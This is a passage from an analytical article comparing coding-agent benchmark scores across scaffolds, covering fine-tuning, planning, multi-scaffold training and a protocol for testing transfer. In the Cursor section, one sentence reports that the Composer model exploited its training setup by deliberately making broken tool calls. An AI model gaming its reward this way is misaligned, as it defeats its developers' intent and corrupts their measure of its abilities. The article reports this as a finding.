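Some of the scores also reflect differences in setup. Five of the six OpenHands scores, including those of all four trained models, come from other reports. SERA's was measured with a 64,000-token context window, about twice the length used in its training. Claude Code has a fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens, which left SERA and Nex-N1 almost no room for input. Their requests failed until the researchers extended the models' context windows, and the table shows the scores after that change.

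### Does fine-tuning cause the differences?

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because the base models' scores vary less. To test this, the next table compares each model's best and worst scores in three ways.

| Model | Gap in points | Gap in points without OpenHands | Loss as a share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 21.0 | 15.2 | 72% |
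| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 44.2 | 35.8 | 84% |
| SERA-32B | 27.8 | 9.4 | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (base) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 49% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 29.3 | 25.6 | 59% |

Every trained model has a wider gap in points than its base model, which supports the conclusion, but a model that solves few tasks has few points to lose. As a share of its best score, the base Qwen3-32B loses more than SERA or Nex-N1. SWE-Lego loses more than the base model only because of the parser failure in OpenCode, and without that scaffold its loss would be 29%. SERA's wide gap depends on an OpenHands score taken from another report. Across the three scaffolds that Thangarajah and colleagues ran themselves, SERA's scores vary less than the base model's.

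The Nebius model supports their conclusion best, because its gap is wider than its base model's on all three measures. The evidence from the Qwen3-32B family is mixed. A fall from 29% to 8% is large, and it was present before any of this fine-tuning, although Thangarajah and colleagues describe the base models' scores as comparable across scaffolds. A trained model's gain over its base model in each scaffold is therefore more informative than its score alone.

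### Planning habits as an explanation

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that planning habits are a major cause. To test how much a plan helps, they ran a different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, in Claude Code. The model passed 42.8% of tasks without a plan, 48.2% with a plan it wrote itself, and 57.8% with a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The 15-point gain shows that a good plan from a stronger model helps a lot, but it does little to explain why a model does worse in an unfamiliar scaffold. The planning model could explore the code for up to 500 turns, and its plan could name the faulty function and describe the fix, which would help in any scaffold. When the Nebius and Nex-N1 models wrote their own plans in Claude Code and OpenCode, their scores rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 points. With a plan, the Nebius model reached 38.0% in OpenCode, still almost 12 points below its OpenHands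 score.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful attempts by another model, GLM-4.7, in Claude Code. Each attempt was a plan followed by the work. The table shows the pass rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Scaffold | No plan | Own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training version) | 42.8% → 52.8% (+10.0) | 48.2% → 55.8% (+7.6) |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% (+1.6) | 47.4% → 49.4% (+2.0) |
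| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% (+3.8) | 37.2% → 42.4% (+5.2) |

The paper reports gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, but these compare the trained model with a plan to the base model without one. With the same planning for both models, the OpenCode gain is small enough to be noise. The mini-SWE-agent gain is probably real, since it appears both with and without a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues see these results as evidence of a planning skill that transfers. Some of the gain seems to transfer, but most of it was limited to the training scaffold, as it was for the Nebius model.

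The results also don't establish that the model learned to plan. A version trained only on the planning turns scored 53.8% in Claude Code without a plan, about the same as the version trained on complete attempts. But planning turns also contain Claude Code's tool calls and prompts, so general familiarity with the scaffold could explain this score equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no control for the effect of seeing successful attempts, such as training on the work without the plans.

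The fine-tuned model also scored 54.6% without a plan in a newer version of Claude Code, slightly more than in the version it had trained with. Nobody ran the base model in the new version, so the gain from fine-tuning there is unknown.

### Training in many scaffolds

A developer can also train in several scaffolds from the start. DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode and Pi, and in three modes of its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek also merged models from separate runs in different scaffolds and continued training the merged model.

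DeepSeek then tested the finished model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark that shares its name with the agent mentioned earlier. The table also shows whether DeepSeek lists each scaffold as part of the reinforcement learning.

| Scaffold | Named in training | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
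| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The best and worst scores differ by 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. Some of the Terminal-Bench gap is probably noise, because with three attempts at each of 89 tasks and a 13% flip rate, the scores of eight equally good scaffolds would typically span about 4 points. The model is therefore usable in all eight scaffolds, and none causes a collapse like SWE-Lego's in OpenCode. Four versions of Claude Code scored within 1.4 points of each other on each benchmark.

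DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds and don't depend on any one scaffold's conventions. But most of the scores in the table come from scaffolds the model had trained in. Mini-SWE-agent is only partly new to it, because it offers a single Bash tool, like the Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness. Codex is the best test of an unfamiliar scaffold, and the model scored about as well there as in OpenCode, where it had trained. This is encouraging, but without an earlier version's scores in Codex, we can't tell how much of the gain from training carried over.

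DeepSeek's main comparison with other models uses its model's 74.2% score in mini-SWE-agent, the benchmark's official setup. That score is 0.2 points above Claude Opus 5's. In Codex or OpenCode, the same model would be more than 8 points behind that Opus 5 score.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much larger than the models in the DCAS study and had far more training, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of using many scaffolds. The comparison does weaken Thangarajah and colleagues' conclusion that mixing scaffolds isn't enough. They cite Nex-N1, which trained on mixed formats but did badly in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mixing may not have been enough for Nex-N1, but one model's results don't show that other mixes would also fail.

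### Training without an agent loop

If some of the gain from training is real skill at repairing code, practicing repair alone should help in any scaffold. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 30-billion-parameter model. In one training stage, the model received a bug report and the relevant code and wrote a repair in a single response, without tools. A second model judged the repair, because most tasks had no environment for running tests.

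The trained model was then evaluated on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, with four attempts per task. Agentless Mini retrieves five likely files and has the model write a repair, much as in training. OpenHands has a full agent loop.

| Scaffold | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless Mini | 41.9% | 44.3% | +2.4 |
| OpenHands | 49.8% | 50.8% | +1.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that better code repair can carry over to other scaffolds. The direction is plausible, but the OpenHands gain is weak evidence because, at a 13% flip rate, noise alone would give the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. An earlier comparison in the same report also found a gain in OpenHands. Fine-tuning on a mix of agent attempts and single-response tasks gave 49.9%, compared with 48.9% for agent attempts alone.

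The model had also already been trained on 125,000 examples of agent work in OpenHands, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. At most, the experiment shows that training without an agent loop can slightly improve a model that can already work as an agent. A model without that experience might gain nothing, since Xie and colleagues found that training on self-contained programming problems transferred poorly to SWE-bench.

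### Training in the product's own scaffold

Transfer to other scaffolds matters less to a company that controls both the model and the scaffold. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training designed to match the product. The model trained with the same kinds of tools as Cursor's editor, connected to a copy of the company's production servers. Test runs used a fixed version of the real product, so they measured what users would get.

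Matched training also lets the model learn tasks that other scaffolds handle with fixed rules. When a long attempt fills the context window, Composer 2 writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so training favours summaries that keep the necessary details. Cursor found that these summaries consistently led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than summaries requested with a separate prompt.

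The training tools did not fully match the product's, because Cursor made some stricter to encourage precise calls and removed others. It also watched for bad habits, such as using only the terminal, and added rewards to correct them. A close match does not prevent a model from exploiting its training setup, as Composer did by deliberately making broken tool calls.

Cursor also published scores for the base model, Kimi K2.5, which make it possible to calculate the gain.

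| Benchmark | Composer 2 in Cursor | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 61.3% | 36.0% | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 65.1% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 61.7% | 47.3% | 50.8% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, when both ran in Cursor's scaffold, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Kimi K2.5's developer reports. Training may have mainly helped the model overcome a disadvantage in Cursor's scaffold. These scores can't confirm that, because the developer may also have used a more generous setup. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored about 11 points higher than even the developer's reported score, so it probably acquired some skills that are not specific to Cursor. Running both models in a third scaffold would be a better test.

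The gain is real for Cursor's users, whatever its source. The most relevant result for them is the 25-point improvement on CursorBench, which uses tasks from the company's own engineers. Comparisons with competing models are harder to interpret. Composer 2 leads GLM-5 by 6.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's scaffold, but GLM-5's developer reports a score of 73.3%, almost the same as Composer 2's. Of the models compared in Cursor's scaffold, only the Composer models had trained for it.

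### Choosing where to train

The right choice depends on where the model will run:

- A company that ships the model in its own product should train in that product's scaffold, as Cursor does. It should retest the model whenever the scaffold changes, but it doesn't need good scores elsewhere.
- A team that wants to use an open model in one particular scaffold can fine-tune it on successful attempts there. The DCAS study gained 10 points in Claude Code with only 576 of them.
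- A developer that releases a model for general use should train in several scaffolds with different tools and formats. It should publish the score for each one, because an average could hide a failure like SWE-Lego's.
- A researcher who claims that a method makes models better at coding needs to show a gain in scaffolds that were not part of the training, however the model was trained.

Training without an agent loop uses fewer resources because it doesn't require a working environment for each task. The Nemotron results support using it to supplement training in a scaffold, but not to replace that training.

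### A protocol for testing transfer

The test compares the base and trained models across scaffolds, much like the two-by-two table for attributing gains.

1. Before training, set aside at least two scaffolds that differ from the training scaffold and from each other. One could offer only a shell and another a full set of special tools. A renamed scaffold with the same tools and prompts doesn't count, and neither does one that appears in the training records. The base model may have practised in a scaffold too, so its developer's documentation is worth checking.

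2. Run both models on a few dozen tasks first, to check that each scaffold's parser reads their tool calls and that its context and output limits suit them. A connection failure is not a failed task. Thangarajah and colleagues excluded Codex because it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges with their translation software.

3. If the parser rejects a model's format, report the score with the original parser and again with a translation layer. The original score is the relevant one for a user who can't change the scaffold. The translated score is a better measure of what the model can do.

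4. Run the base and trained models in every scaffold with the same tasks, limits and planning steps. Calculate the gain in each one, and then the share that carries over:

   share carried over = gain in the new scaffold / gain in the training scaffold

For the Nebius model in mini-SWE-agent, this share is 6.4 / 24.5, or 26%. The share is unreliable when the gain in the training scaffold is small, so evaluators should report the gains as well. A low share doesn't prove that the model learned little, because a habit that doesn't suit the new scaffold can lower the model's score even if it learned a real skill.

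5. Run enough attempts to compare the gains. If the base and trained models disagree on a quarter of 500 tasks, the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A single run of each system would then reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

6. Keep at least one scaffold out of all decisions during development. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the score in a held-out scaffold improves, that scaffold no longer tests transfer, even if the model never trained in it.
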